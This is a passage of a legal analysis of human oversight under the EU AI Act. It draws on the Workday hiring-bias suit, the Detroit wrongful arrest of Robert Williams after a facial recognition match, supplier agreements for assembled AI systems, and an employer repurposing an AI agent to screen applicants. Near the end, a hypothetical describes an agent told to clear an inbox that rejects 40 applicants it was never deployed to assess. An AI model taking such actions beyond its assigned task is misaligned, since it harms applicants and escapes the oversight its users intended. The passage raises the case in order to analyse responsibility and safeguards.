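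On 16 May 2025, the court preliminarily certified a collective action on age discrimination, which lets applicants aged 40 or over join by opting in. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the bar for this step is low. Workday had argued that its tools might affect applicants differently at different employers, for instance if a tool trained itself on each employer's workforce. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), the court did not accept this as a reason against a collective action, because the common injury was losing the chance to compete on equal terms. In June 2026, the same court also allowed claims under California law to proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the alleged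 design and operation of the tools in California was enough of a link to the state.

On 14 September 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to certify a class action covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed certification on 10 November and asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday calls itself a software vendor that made none of the decisions in dispute. It says that each customer switches on and configures the three challenged features, and that recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject, so a court could only judge job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the people who joined the collective.

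Workday's argument from similar outcomes is weaker than it looks, because rejection is the normal result of a job application. The plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But they also cite testimony that applicants submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting product in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers, or roughly one for every 13 applications. At that rate, an applicant would be rejected by employers in both groups even if the software treated some people unfairly. A useful test would compare rejection rates for similar applicants with and without the feature. That may be difficult for age, since Workday says the data the parties exchanged do not include it.

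The argument about who decided matters more for the division between provider and deployer. Under the agency theory, Workday's legal exposure depends on how much of the employer's function it took over. A vendor therefore has a reason to keep a recruiter formally in charge, for example by requiring a click before each rejection. That click would not be enough for a provider under Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires effective oversight.

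Good logs would settle part of the dispute by showing which features were active and whom the software had scored. Without them, Workday can say there is no evidence of scoring, and applicants have little evidence beyond how quickly they were rejected.

Judge Rita Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. They concern whether applicants can sue together, and the court has not yet ruled on whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

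## A wrongful arrest after a facial recognition match

On 9 January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home for stealing watches, after facial recognition software wrongly linked him to a picture of the thief. The applicants in the Workday case cannot yet show who, if anyone, reviewed the software's output, but Williams can because his lawsuit against the city made the records public. Several people handled the match, and none of them stopped the arrest.

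These events happened in Michigan before the AI Act existed, so the Act did not govern them. But they are a good test of Article 14(5), which requires two people to confirm an identification before anyone acts on it.

### How the search produced Williams's photo

In October 2018, a man took five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The security video showed him at an angle, in poor light, with a baseball cap shading his face. Five months later, Detroit police sent three stills to the Michigan State Police for a facial recognition search. *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (King, 2023) reconstructs what happened next. King was an expert for Williams, the man wrongly arrested, but he based his account largely on police records and sworn testimony.

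The State Police used a system from DataWorks Plus, which PBS's *Detroit police challenged over face recognition flaws* also names as the supplier. The system ran two algorithms from other firms, Rank One Computing and NEC. Each algorithm compared one still with about 49 million photos, including driving licence and arrest photos, and returned 243 candidates. An expired licence photo of Williams came ninth on the Rank One list. His current licence photo was in the same database but appeared on neither list, which King considers an obvious sign that the match was questionable.

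The State Police system appears to have had no effective minimum similarity score. If the thief was not in the database, it would therefore still return full lists of candidates, all of them wrong. The still was also very poor. King estimates that it had 17 to 20 pixels between the eyes, whereas vendors had reported success with about 35 in otherwise nearly ideal conditions.

The analyst ran the same still through an FBI system, which returned no candidates. The reason is unknown, but King thinks the image quality was probably too low. If so, the FBI software was a better safeguard for Williams than any of the human reviewers were.

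### The warning and the human checks

A State Police analyst picked Williams from the 486 results and compared his face with the still. The analyst noted in Michigan State Police's *Investigative Lead Report Supplemental Information* (2024) that the hat hid the forehead and eyebrows and that hair hid the chin, but that the eyes, nose, mouth, cheeks and facial hair appeared "to be consistent". According to King, the image had too little detail to show any uniquely identifying feature.

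The analyst then sent a supervisor the still and the photo of Williams, but not the other candidates, and the supervisor approved the match four minutes later. Michigan State Police's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes this step as peer review by trained examiners. But the supervisor only had to judge whether two pictures looked alike, which is much easier to get wrong when software has searched 49 million photos for a lookalike.

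The report sent to Detroit had a warning in capital letters. ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), filed by Williams's lawyers, reproduces the warning, which described the match as "an investigative lead only" and "not probable cause to arrest" and called for further investigation.

Detroit's crime intelligence unit forwarded the report without comparing the faces. A detective then showed six photos, including one of Williams, to a security contractor who had seen the thief only on video. The contractor chose Williams. The complaint alleges that an officer had already told her about the match and that she compared the photos with a still from the video. The detective may have thought this line-up was the further investigation the warning required, but it added almost no new evidence.

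The detective wrote in the warrant request that facial recognition "came back with a hit". According to the ACLU complaint, the sergeant who approved the request had no investigative experience, and neither the prosecutor's office nor the magistrate received the video. Williams spent about 30 hours in detention. Prosecutors later dropped the case, and the Daily Herald quotes their apology.

### What the 2024 settlement changed

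Detroit settled the lawsuit in June 2024 without admitting liability. It agreed to pay Williams $300,000, as White (2024) reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, and to change its procedures. The agreement, attached to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), includes these rules:

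- Police may not arrest anyone, or request a warrant, on the strength of a match and a line-up alone. They need additional independent and reliable evidence.
- Before holding a line-up, they need an independent reason to suspect the person. Only eyewitnesses may take part, and the procedure must be blind.
- Two examiners and a supervisor must sign off each match.
- Examiners must reject unsuitable images. Their paperwork must disclose flaws in the image and list any other photos of the same person in the database.
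- Police may use facial recognition only for certain violent crimes and first-degree home invasion, so the watch theft would not qualify.

The police also had to audit past cases going back to February 2017, and the court can enforce the agreement for four years.

The rules on evidence and line-ups address the worst failure, which was treating a line-up based on the match as confirmation of the match. The sign-off rule changes less because, according to the complaint, Detroit had required a second examiner since April 2019, a month after the Williams search, but did not apply the rule to older matches. That requirement did not prevent the later wrongful arrest of a woman named Woodruff. After her case, the police also required two captains to review warrant requests, according to Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues*. The settlement's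 sign-off rule also does not expressly require the second examiner to work without knowing the first one's choice.

### How a provider could ensure a second check

If the same events took place in the EU once the high-risk rules apply, DataWorks Plus would probably be the provider, since it supplied the assembled system. The State Police would be the deployer.

Article 14(5) covers remote biometric identification systems, which identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance. Under the European Commission's consolidated text, the provider's measures must "ensure" that the deployer takes no action or decision based on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The provider is therefore responsible for a result that depends on people it does not employ. It could try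 to ensure this result in three ways.

The provider could rely on **an instruction alone**, using the manual to tell the deployer to have two people check every match. The word "ensure" in Article 14(5) suggests that the provider must do more, especially when it could easily build a lock. An instruction does not physically prevent anything, and the wrongful arrest in Detroit happened even though the detective had a warning in capital letters. A provider could still argue that an instruction is enough, because Article 14(5) refers back to the measures in Article 14(3), which include deployer-implemented ones, and Article 26 obliges the deployer to follow the manual.

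The software could include a two-login lock, which withholds a candidate's name until two different accounts have confirmed the match. The provider can test this before sale. The deployer still has to give accounts only to qualified people and stop staff from sharing passwords. The lock would not have helped Williams, because the analyst and the supervisor would both have logged in and confirmed the match.

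The software could support a blind second review by giving the second examiner the still and a shuffled set of candidates, while hiding the similarity scores and which candidate the first examiner chose. It would release a name only if both examiners chose the same person, and either could answer "none of them". At ten seconds per face, reviewing all 486 results would take 81 minutes. A set of 20 that included the first examiner's choice would take just over three minutes, which is less time than the supervisor had.

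It is unclear whether the Act requires a blind review. Requiring two people to verify a match "separately" would add little if the second could just endorse the first person's choice. But recital 73 warns against unnecessary burdens and delays, and suggests that recording the two verifications in the logs could be enough. A provider that builds only the lock therefore has a reasonable defence, even though a check as weak as the one in Michigan would satisfy the lock.

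Article 14(5) also restricts only decisions "by the deployer". The State Police passed on a lead, but the Detroit police made the arrest. If the Detroit police did not count as a deployer, the rule might not apply to the arrest itself. A lock that kept the system from releasing a name until the match was confirmed would partly close this gap.

The provider could also prevent some bad matches from reaching an examiner. King recommends a filter that rejects poor images, and notes that commercial systems usually have one but may let users switch it off. According to the complaint, DataWorks Plus told Detroit in its bid that images could be "unsearchable" if their angle and lighting were not sufficiently corrected. A minimum image quality that the deployer could not lower might have stopped the Williams search before there was a result to verify.

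### Whether a second examiner judges independently

Experiments suggest that people who know an earlier verdict tend to shift their own judgement towards it. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked volunteers to judge whether pairs of photos showed the same person. Some pairs were labelled with a supposed earlier decision, and the researchers varied the labels so that each pair appeared sometimes with one verdict and sometimes with the other. The table shows how often volunteers judged that the photos matched.

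| Label | Photos of different people (false match) | Photos of the same person (correct match) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The labels changed how much similarity volunteers required before calling two faces a match, but did not make them worse at telling faces apart. The effect was almost the same whether the label supposedly came from a computer or a person, so hiding the software's score from a second examiner is not enough if that examiner still learns a colleague's decision.

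Suppose two people each wrongly accept 19% of non-matching pairs, and their errors are independent. Both will then accept 3.6% of them. If hearing that the first person saw a match raises the second person's error rate to 25%, the figure becomes 4.8%, about a third higher. Blind review would prevent that increase, but a close lookalike can still fool both people for the same reason, so both figures would probably be higher in practice.

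In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people judged each pair of faces alone, then saw a simulated system's answer and decided again. Their average accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%, but the system alone scored 92.3%. After people saw a wrong answer from the system, their accuracy fell by 31% to 45% of its initial level, depending on how long they had viewed the faces. Those figures are imprecise because the system made only two errors in each time condition. Still, people followed some of its mistakes even after committing to their own answer, and overruled some of its correct answers.

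An examiner in a police search cannot avoid the software's influence entirely, because the software chose the candidates. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) suggest adding faces of people known to be innocent, such as people who had died before the crime, so that an examiner who picked one would be making a known error. They also recommend blind verification. In their experiment, random confidence scores changed how similar the faces seemed but not whom participants identified, so a displayed score does not always change a decision.

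All three studies tested members of the public, and trained examiners may be more cautious. But the studies give a provider good reason to hide the first verdict and to record each examiner's own judgement before showing them anyone else's.

### The exception for police and border authorities

EU or national law can lift the two-person requirement for systems used in policing, migration, border control or asylum if it treats the requirement as "disproportionate". A police force cannot make this exception itself. The exception can reasonably be defended when an officer has to act within minutes and no qualified colleague is available. That argument would have been weak in Detroit, where ten months passed between the match and the arrest.

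A provider that sells to several countries could supply the system with the lock switched on and let deployers switch it off only where the law allows. The rest of Article 14 and the deployer's duty to appoint a suitable overseer would still apply.

Article 26(10) also requires police who search recorded images to obtain authorisation, beforehand or within 48 hours, from a judicial authority or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to judicial review. They must limit each use to what a specific investigation strictly requires, document it in the police file and submit annual reports.

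However, police do not need authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. The search for the watch thief would probably fall under this exemption, so no judge would have had to approve it.

The most important remaining protection would be the rule that law enforcement authorities may not make a decision with an adverse legal effect "based solely on the output" of such a system. The rule is not limited to deployers, so it would cover Detroit's decision to arrest Williams even if only the State Police had deployed the software.

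The rule is more sensibly read as requiring evidence that does not depend on the match. The detective could argue that the arrest was not based solely on the output, because two examiners and a contractor had agreed with it. But if that were enough, police could satisfy the rule by asking one more person to look at the same picture. For example, police could have checked Williams's whereabouts at the time of the theft, when, according to the complaint, he was driving home from work outside Detroit.

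The *SCHUFA* judgment offers some support for that reading, since the Court of Justice considered how decisive the machine's output was when it interpreted a similar phrase in the GDPR. But no court has applied that reasoning to Article 26(10). The Detroit settlement is clearer because it expressly rules out an arrest based on a match and a line-up alone. Article 26(10) lets Member States pass stricter laws on these searches, so they could adopt the same rule without waiting for a court to interpret "solely".

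## A system assembled from other companies' components

The system in the Detroit case ran two algorithms that DataWorks Plus had not written. Many companies build products this way, and a firm that buys most of its technology can build in an oversight measure only if its suppliers' components support it.

Suppose the firm that sells the ranking tool wrote little of it. The tool has four outside components:

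- A general-purpose AI model, bought from a model company, summarises each application and scores it.
- A cloud host runs the model and stores the applications.
- An open-source library draws the recruiter's screen.
- An outside web service, which the tool calls at run time, matches foreign degrees to domestic ones.

The firm is still the provider, so it is responsible for the oversight of the whole tool. It would struggle to avoid the high-risk requirements by arguing that no single component is high-risk. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft classification guidelines also cover interconnected AI systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose.

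A nurse with a foreign degree might apply while the degree service is offline. The service returns nothing, the model treats the missing reply as if the nurse had no degree, and the nurse scores 22. The recruiter sees a low score and a well-written summary that does not mention the degree. This can happen even if no component is defective, but the combination needs a warning, and only the firm is in a position to see that.

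### What the written agreement must cover

Under Article 25(4), the firm must have a written agreement with each third party that supplies something "used or integrated" in the tool. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25* lists AI systems, AI models, tools, services, components and processes. The requirement therefore covers the cloud host, even though the firm only uses its service. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88*, which reproduces that part of the Act's explanatory text, also lists inputs for training, testing and evaluating models.

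The agreement must specify the necessary information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance. The firm might need the model company to provide a list of known errors (information), an option to return the source passage for each statement in a summary (a capability), a test account running the same version customers will use (technical access), and an engineer to answer questions after an incident (other assistance).

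This help has to enable the firm to comply fully with the Act, but it need only reflect "the generally acknowledged state of the art". If there is no generally accepted way to explain why a large model gave an application 41 points, the model company does not have to invent one. The firm still has to give recruiters an output they can interpret, which it could do by using the model only to extract facts, such as years of experience, and calculating the score with a formula that recruiters can read.

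The Digital Omnibus added "AI model" to the list of items that require a written agreement, and made no other change to that sentence. The original Act already required the agreement, although A&O Shearman places it among the provisions that emerged in the final negotiations. The addition probably confirms what the law already meant, because a model is a component in the ordinary sense, and the open-source exemption would not have needed to mention general-purpose models if the rule did not already cover models.

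### Open-source components

Article 25(4) does not apply to third parties that make tools, services, processes or components publicly available under a free and open-source licence, so the maintainers of the interface library have no obligations to the firm under this rule. The firm must still make sure that the library works, for example that it does not hide the last line of a warning on a small screen, but the firm can read the code, repair it and keep using a version it has tested.

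The degree service is different. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) points out that web services are often free to use but typically have no open-source licence. A free service can therefore still need a written agreement.

The exemption does not cover general-purpose AI models, so if the firm downloaded an openly licensed one instead of buying one, the developer would still fall under Article 25(4). This makes sense in terms of risk, because the model influences the ranking more than anything else in the tool. But it is hard to carry out, because when thousands of firms have downloaded a model, its developer may not know who most of them are.

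The July amendment also makes it less clear whether the exemption covers AI models that are not general-purpose, such as a small open-source model made only to extract dates from CVs. The main list now names "AI model" separately from "components", but the exemption does not mention AI models in general. The exemption probably still covers such a model, because it excludes only general-purpose models, which implies that other models are still among the exempt components.

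### Components of regulated products

When a high-risk AI system is a safety component of a product covered by Section A of Annex I, the product manufacturer counts as the system's provider in two cases under Article 25(3). The first is when the system is placed on the market together with the product under the manufacturer's name or trademark. The second is when the system is put into service under that name or trademark after the product is on the market.

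If an insulin pump maker buys dosing software from a specialist and sells it inside the pump under its own brand, the pump maker is the provider and has to ensure human oversight of the doses. The specialist is a component supplier. Patients and hospitals then have one company to turn to, though it may understand the dosing model less well than the specialist does.

This could change for some products, because the Commission may limit requirements that product law already covers. The final Omnibus text from the Council of the EU (2026) applies that power to Articles 14 and 25 and gives the Commission until 2 August 2027 to use it. The power does not cover hiring tools.

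### Documentation that model companies already owe

Under Article 53(1)(b), companies that provide general-purpose AI models also must give documentation to firms that intend to build the models into their own systems. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies that sign the voluntary code commit to keeping this documentation up to date and giving relevant parts of it to these firms.

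The code's standard form also helps authorities assess high-risk systems built on another company's model. Under the code's transparency chapter, which the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025, the AI Office can request items from the form that national authorities strictly need for this task. The authorities must keep the information confidential. An authority investigating the ranking tool could therefore learn things about the model that the firm does not know.

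Schnurr regards the form as a natural starting point for agreements under Article 25(4), but adds that high-risk uses may need more, because the form applies to every general-purpose model. General documentation probably doesn't cover how well the model summarises a nurse's career history in Polish, for example. If the firm fine-tunes the model (trains it further on its own data), it may also become the provider of the resulting model, and would then have to produce some of this documentation itself.

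### Model contract terms

A small firm has little chance of negotiating special terms with a large model company, so a standard contract would help. Article 25(4) allows the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees general-purpose models, to recommend voluntary contract terms. These must be free of charge, and the AI Office must take into account the contractual requirements of particular sectors. According to Recital 90, the terms are meant to make cooperation along the value chain easier.

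The Omnibus did not update this part of the paragraph, which still refers only to suppliers of "tools, services, components or processes". On a literal reading, the standard terms might not cover AI models, the inputs for which the firm most needs them. The AI Office can reasonably treat models as components and include them.

It does not seem to have published any terms yet. Existing EU clauses serve a different purpose. Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* describes March 2025 templates for public bodies that buy AI from outside suppliers. A city council could use them to buy the ranking tool, but the firm would need a different contract with its model company. The European Commission (2025) calls the high-risk template a working document that does not reflect its official position. Private clauses from SCL (2024), a society for technology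 lawyers, include a section on third-party suppliers to providers, but they predate the amendment.

### Direct requests or a chain of requests

Schnurr's paper, which CERRE published in June 2026, is the most detailed attempt so far to work out how Article 25(4) could operate. The views are Schnurr's own, but CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series it belongs to. Microsoft sells AI services to other businesses, so it has an interest in how far suppliers' duties extend.

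Schnurr compares two ways for information to reach the provider. In a direct arrangement, the firm makes an agreement with every company whose input ends up in the tool. In a chain, the firm deals only with the companies it buys from, and each of them gets the information it needs from its own suppliers. If the firm buys the model through the cloud host's catalogue, for example, it would ask the host about the model's errors, and the host would ask the model company.

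The text of Article 25(4) suggests direct agreements, since it mentions only the provider and the third party. Schnurr nevertheless prefers a chain, in which each company makes agreements with its own suppliers. One legal argument is that recital 88 refers to inputs "incorporated by the provider", which may exclude inputs that someone else incorporated earlier. The practical argument is stronger, because if four suppliers each relied on five others, the provider would have to negotiate 24 direct agreements, but only four under a chain. CERRE's *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns that a provider may be unable even to identify every company further up the chain.

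But information can be lost along the chain. The model company might tell the host that its latest version sometimes ignores tables. The host has thousands of customers and may pass on only a notice that "performance characteristics have changed". A recruiter reading that notice would not know to check applications that list work experience in a table. Article 25(4) also specifies almost nothing about what the host may demand from the model company, which Schnurr acknowledges is a matter for their contract.

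The best arrangement for oversight is probably for the firm to contract with the host, and for the host's contract with the model company to let the firm ask the model company directly about errors and version changes.

### Which suppliers have to help

Schnurr proposes limiting the duties under Article 25(4) to suppliers with a direct contractual relationship with the provider "concerning that system". Otherwise, rules written for high-risk AI could apply to ordinary digital services whose owners do not know that a hiring tool uses them.

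This is a reasonable answer for the degree service, which may see only anonymous requests. But the condition is not in the Act and is hard to reconcile with the exception for general-purpose models. Someone who downloads an openly licensed model usually has no contract with the developer about a particular hiring tool. If Schnurr's condition applied, the developer would seldom have any obligations, even though the legislators deliberately kept such models within the rule.

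The firm could avoid part of the problem by limiting the tool to a fixed list of services with which it has agreements. Schnurr notes that an AI agent may not connect to a web service until it is running, which makes a prior written agreement practically impossible. A fixed list would make the tool less flexible, but the firm could at least tell recruiters where the degree information comes from.

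On Schnurr's reading, a supplier covered by the rule has to answer only requests that relate to a specific obligation of the provider, and the provider can ask for more when the component has a greater effect on the system's risks. The firm could therefore ask the model company for detailed test results, but could ask the host mainly for information about interruptions, storage and logs.

It is less clear whether a supplier can avoid these duties by forbidding high-risk use. Article 25(2), which covers systems that someone else turns into high-risk ones, has an exception for providers that clearly rule this out, but Article 25(4) does not. Schnurr argues that suppliers should be able to exclude high-risk uses in their terms, unless they market the component for such uses or know about the use and accept it.

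The legislators amended both paragraphs in July and still left the exception out of Article 25(4), which counts against reading one into it. But Article 25(4) does not clearly oblige a company to sell to anyone. If the firm secretly ignores the model company's ban on hiring uses, it can hardly demand help with such a use. The ban should make no difference, though, if the model company's sales team has seen a demonstration of the ranking tool and sent a quote. Schnurr's exception for knowing suppliers handles both situations well, even though it has little basis in the text.

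### Missing logs behind an interface

Providers have to keep only the logs under their control. Schnurr explains that they typically can't access logs generated inside a component they reach through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. With cloud services, they may have only partial access.

Suppose an application is nine pages long and the host passes only the first six to the model. The last three pages contain the candidate's most recent job. The firm's own log records that it sent nine pages and received a score of 35, and the recruiter sees nothing unusual. The host's log records that the model received only six pages.

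The firm can record what it sends to and receives from each component, how long each reply takes, and which model version the supplier reports. No supplier can prevent this built-in measure. But these records would not reveal the missing pages, so the firm also needs the host to report when it shortens an input. Schnurr suggests that suppliers disclose whether they keep logs and share relevant logs when the provider suspects a risk.

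The provider may also need component suppliers' help to investigate a serious incident. According to Schnurr, Article 73 does not require them to cooperate with the provider, so any such duty has to come from Article 25(4). The firm should settle in advance who will release which logs, and how quickly. It should also ask the model company to report incidents in other customers' systems, since a model that misreads foreign job titles in one hiring tool will probably do so in another.

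### What each supplier contributes to the five abilities

Schnurr identifies the information suppliers may need to share for risk management, data governance, accuracy, logging and monitoring, but leaves human oversight, among other requirements, for later. The table below borrows some of his categories, but it is an original analysis for the ranking tool and has no official status. Each row covers one of the five abilities in Article 14(4). The last column shows what the firm has to check itself because it cannot demand help from the library's maintainers.

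| Ability | Model company | Cloud host | Degree service | Interface library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand limits and notice anomalies | Languages and documents tested, known errors, notice of new versions | Alerts about outages and shortened inputs | Countries covered, age of data, a distinct reply for "not found" | Warnings appear on every screen |
| Stay aware of automation bias | How often confident summaries are wrong | Accurate time stamps, to reveal rushed reviews | How certain each match is | No default makes accepting easier than overriding |
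| Interpret the output | The passage behind each statement, and the limits of any explanation | Which model version produced each score | Source and date of each match | Long explanations appear in full |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Little, because the override changes the firm's own ranking | Original applications and earlier rankings | A way to report a wrong match | The override saves correctly |
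| Intervene or stop | A command that cancels a running batch | A stop that loses no applications | A prompt error message | The stop control works even when the host is slow |

The firm needs the model company most for understanding the system and interpreting its output, and the host most for reversing that output or stopping the system. Even with excellent documentation from the model company, the firm could not restore last week's ranking if the host had deleted it.

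The firm also has to combine the suppliers' answers. The degree service may report that it covers 60 countries, and the model company may report that its model handles missing data well. The firm can't tell from either statement what happens to the nurse's score when the service is offline, so it has to test that itself and then decide whether the tool should hold back the affected applications or mark them for a recruiter.

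### Which gaps the firm can pass to the employer

If the model company refuses to identify the passages behind its summaries, the firm might argue that an explanation display is not "technically feasible", so Article 14(3)(a) no longer requires it to build one. The firm could then tell recruiters to read every application in full.

Whether an oversight measure is feasible should depend on what is technically possible, including with another model or a different design. A firm that cannot build a display with the component it has can argue with some force that the measure is infeasible, but the firm chose that component. If a supplier's refusal to share information made a measure infeasible, providers could reduce their duties by buying from secretive suppliers, and Article 25(4) would have the opposite of its intended effect. No court has decided this question.

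Passing missing information to the employer makes matters worse, because the employer has even less access to it. Article 25(4) gives rights to the provider, and the employer usually has no contract with the model company. The firm can lawfully assign a task to the employer only if the employer has what it needs to perform it and the measure is appropriate for it under Article 14(3)(b). On that basis, the answer differs for each ability:

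- **Limits and anomalies:** The firm can ask the employer to watch its own results, such as rejection rates. It cannot expect the employer to discover a version change that nobody announced.
- **Automation bias:** The firm has to supply the examples of errors on which the employer's training depends.
- **Interpretation:** This gap mostly stays with the firm. A recruiter can read the application but cannot reconstruct why the model gave it 35 points.
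- **Override:** The stored data behind the control has to come from the firm and its host.
- **Stopping:** The employer can take over only if the host has preserved the applications.

The size of the gap also matters. If the model company has not tested its model on Greek, the firm could instruct recruiters to read Greek applications without looking at the score. If an employer receives 4,000 applications and 2% are in Greek, recruiters would read 80 this way, which would take just under seven hours at five minutes each. If 40% were in Greek, they would read 1,600, which would take about 133 hours. The instruction is probably appropriate for the first employer, but for the second, the firm should use another model or exclude Greek applications from the tool's intended purpose.

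### The suppliers' case and the integrators' case

Component suppliers have good reasons to resist unlimited requests for information. Schnurr mentions source code, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and internal documents as trade secrets, and notes that suppliers may also treat performance data as sensitive. A supplier with many customers could receive a large number of vague questions. If the duties are too heavy or uncertain, suppliers may refuse to serve high-risk uses, including valuable ones such as medical treatment.

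Article 25(5) of the Act protects trade secrets in relation to paragraphs 2 and 3, but not paragraph 4. Paragraph 3 only decides which company counts as the provider, so the legislators may have cited the wrong paragraph. A firm would be unwise to read the omission of paragraph 4 as a right to see everything, because Recital 88 states that suppliers should help without compromising their trade secrets.

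Schnurr suggests disclosing highly sensitive material to an authority or a trusted third party, though he concedes that Article 25(4) gives neither option a separate legal basis. The authority or third party could confirm that the model company has tested for bias, but this would do little for a recruiter who needs to know which applications the model misreads.

Oversight rarely depends on suppliers' most secret material. A recruiter, for example, has no use for model weights. Known errors, version numbers and signs of uncertainty concern the model's behaviour, and customers would eventually discover much of this through use. Suppliers therefore have a strong case for withholding source code but a weak one for withholding a list of known errors.

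A confidentiality agreement can still prevent the firm from telling recruiters about a weakness it knows of. The model company might disclose its error rates on condition that the firm keeps them secret, but Article 13 requires the firm to describe the tool's limitations in the instructions for use. Any agreement under Article 25(4) should therefore let the firm pass on whatever information overseers need.

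The suppliers' other argument, that they cannot foresee how customers will use their products, applies well to the degree service and the library. It is less convincing for the supplier of a general-purpose model. That supplier cannot predict how recruiters will react to a particular summary, and the firm should test this. But the supplier can expect some customers to build hiring tools, and it knows when it is about to replace the model.

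Firms that assemble systems, often called integrators, fear that larger companies will push compliance work onto them. The German AI association KIBV (2026) urged legislators in March to prevent contracts from shifting compliance obligations onto smaller providers "who lack the capacity and control to discharge them". The Omnibus did not add such a ban to Article 25, so the firm's contract with the model company could state that the firm alone is responsible for the accuracy of every score. The model company would still have a duty to agree on the necessary help, but a small firm may have little power to insist on it. Schnurr also accepts that unequal power and information can prevent a fair agreement, and that voluntary cooperation may fail when an incident makes it most necessary.

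The firm controls which components it buys, so the integrators' argument about control is only partly right. It can reject a model that comes without error information, or design the tool so that the model has less influence on the ranking. It has far less control after the sale. If the model company replaces the model overnight, the firm's tests with recruiters no longer apply to the tool its customers are using, and the errors described in the training material may not be the ones the new model makes. The firm's most valuable contract term may therefore be the right to keep a tested version for a fixed period, with enough notice of the next version to repeat the tests and update the instructions.

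## A general-purpose tool turned to a high-risk task

The firm that sold the ranking tool designed it for hiring, even though it bought most of the parts. An employer might instead give the same task to an AI agent it already pays for. An AI agent plans and carries out actions towards a goal, using tools such as email and file storage, with little human supervision. The seller's website, manual and contract describe this agent as an assistant for answering routine email, arranging meetings and filing invoices, and don't mention hiring.

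An HR manager connects the agent to the recruitment inbox and tells it to score 600 applications against a job description, shortlist the best 30 and email rejections to the rest. The agent can't hold rejections for human approval or show what lowered an applicant's score, because the seller didn't expect it to be used to evaluate people. Under Article 25(1)(c), the employer has to supply these safeguards itself.

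### How the employer becomes a provider

The rule applies in four steps, under the European Commission's consolidated text:

1. The agent is already on the market and "has not been classified as high-risk".
2. The employer modifies the agent's intended purpose. It doesn't have to touch the code. CERRE gives the example of a company that sends CVs to a general system with a prepared prompt and gets back a ranked shortlist. The legal trigger is the change of purpose.
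3. The new purpose makes the agent high-risk under Article 6. Annex III covers systems that analyse and filter job applications or evaluate candidates.
4. The Act then treats the employer as a provider, with all the obligations in Article 16.

Having a recruiter approve the shortlist would not prevent this. In its draft guidelines on classification, the European Commission says that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, so a provider cannot escape the high-risk category just by requiring it.

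Article 6(3) exempts systems that do some minor tasks, but never a system that profiles people, for example by using their personal data to predict how well they will do a job. The same agent can therefore be high-risk or not, depending on what the employer uses it for.

| Task | Likely position under the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Arrange interviews | Exempt |
| Check a professional registration against an official register | Exempt |
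| Put details from CVs into a searchable database | Exempt |
| Write a job description from skills a recruiter has chosen | Exempt |
| Decide which skills the job needs | High-risk |
| Score, rank or shortlist applicants | High-risk |

An employer cannot avoid the situation in the last row by splitting the work into small steps, because the Commission would assess an agent's linked actions together if they jointly serve a high-risk purpose. It would exempt a task such as scheduling only if the task is genuinely separable.

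CERRE raises a harder case, in which HR staff rank candidates themselves but use a general-purpose assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills. Staff can move from what looks like preparation, such as a neutral summary, to what looks like evaluation, such as a comparison that names the stronger candidate, by adding a sentence to the prompt. CERRE warns that a low threshold could turn many deployers into providers, contrary to the Act's aim of matching duties to risk.

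### When a use becomes a new purpose

The intended purpose is by definition the use the provider intends, so it is odd that a customer can modify it. The Act also does not define the boundary between misuse and modification.

A sensible test would be whether the organisation has adopted the use. A recruiter who pastes two CVs into the agent on one occasion has misused it, but an HR department that writes a standard prompt and runs it for every vacancy has given the agent a new purpose. The same should apply if managers know that staff paste in CVs every week, even if the written procedure doesn't mention it. The European Commission has promised to explain in detail, in its forthcoming guidelines on Article 25, when a deployer or other third party becomes a provider.

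Agents add a problem that this test does not solve. According to CERRE, an agent may start doing high-risk work that nobody deployed it to do, and Article 25(1)(c) is not well suited to a purpose that emerges from the system's own behaviour. If the employer tells the agent to fill a vacancy, choosing among applicants is part of the goal, so the employer should bear responsibility. But if someone tells it to clear the inbox and it turns down 40 applicants, the employer has not obviously changed the system's intended purpose. The seller could have designed the agent to stop when it meets a job application, but Article 14 does not require that of a system that isn't high-risk.

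### What the employer has to build

As a provider, the employer must identify its oversight measures before it first uses the agent for screening. It probably cannot change the underlying model, but it controls much of what surrounds it. It could:

- remove the agent's permission to send email from the recruitment inbox, so that every rejection waits for a recruiter
- make the agent quote the passage in the application that supports each score
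- log every file the agent opens, in a place the agent cannot edit
- test the agent on old applications, including some with planted errors

Removing the permission is the strongest of these measures because it works even if the agent misunderstands its instructions. The quoted passages help a recruiter check a claim, but they are weaker because they may not be what caused the score.

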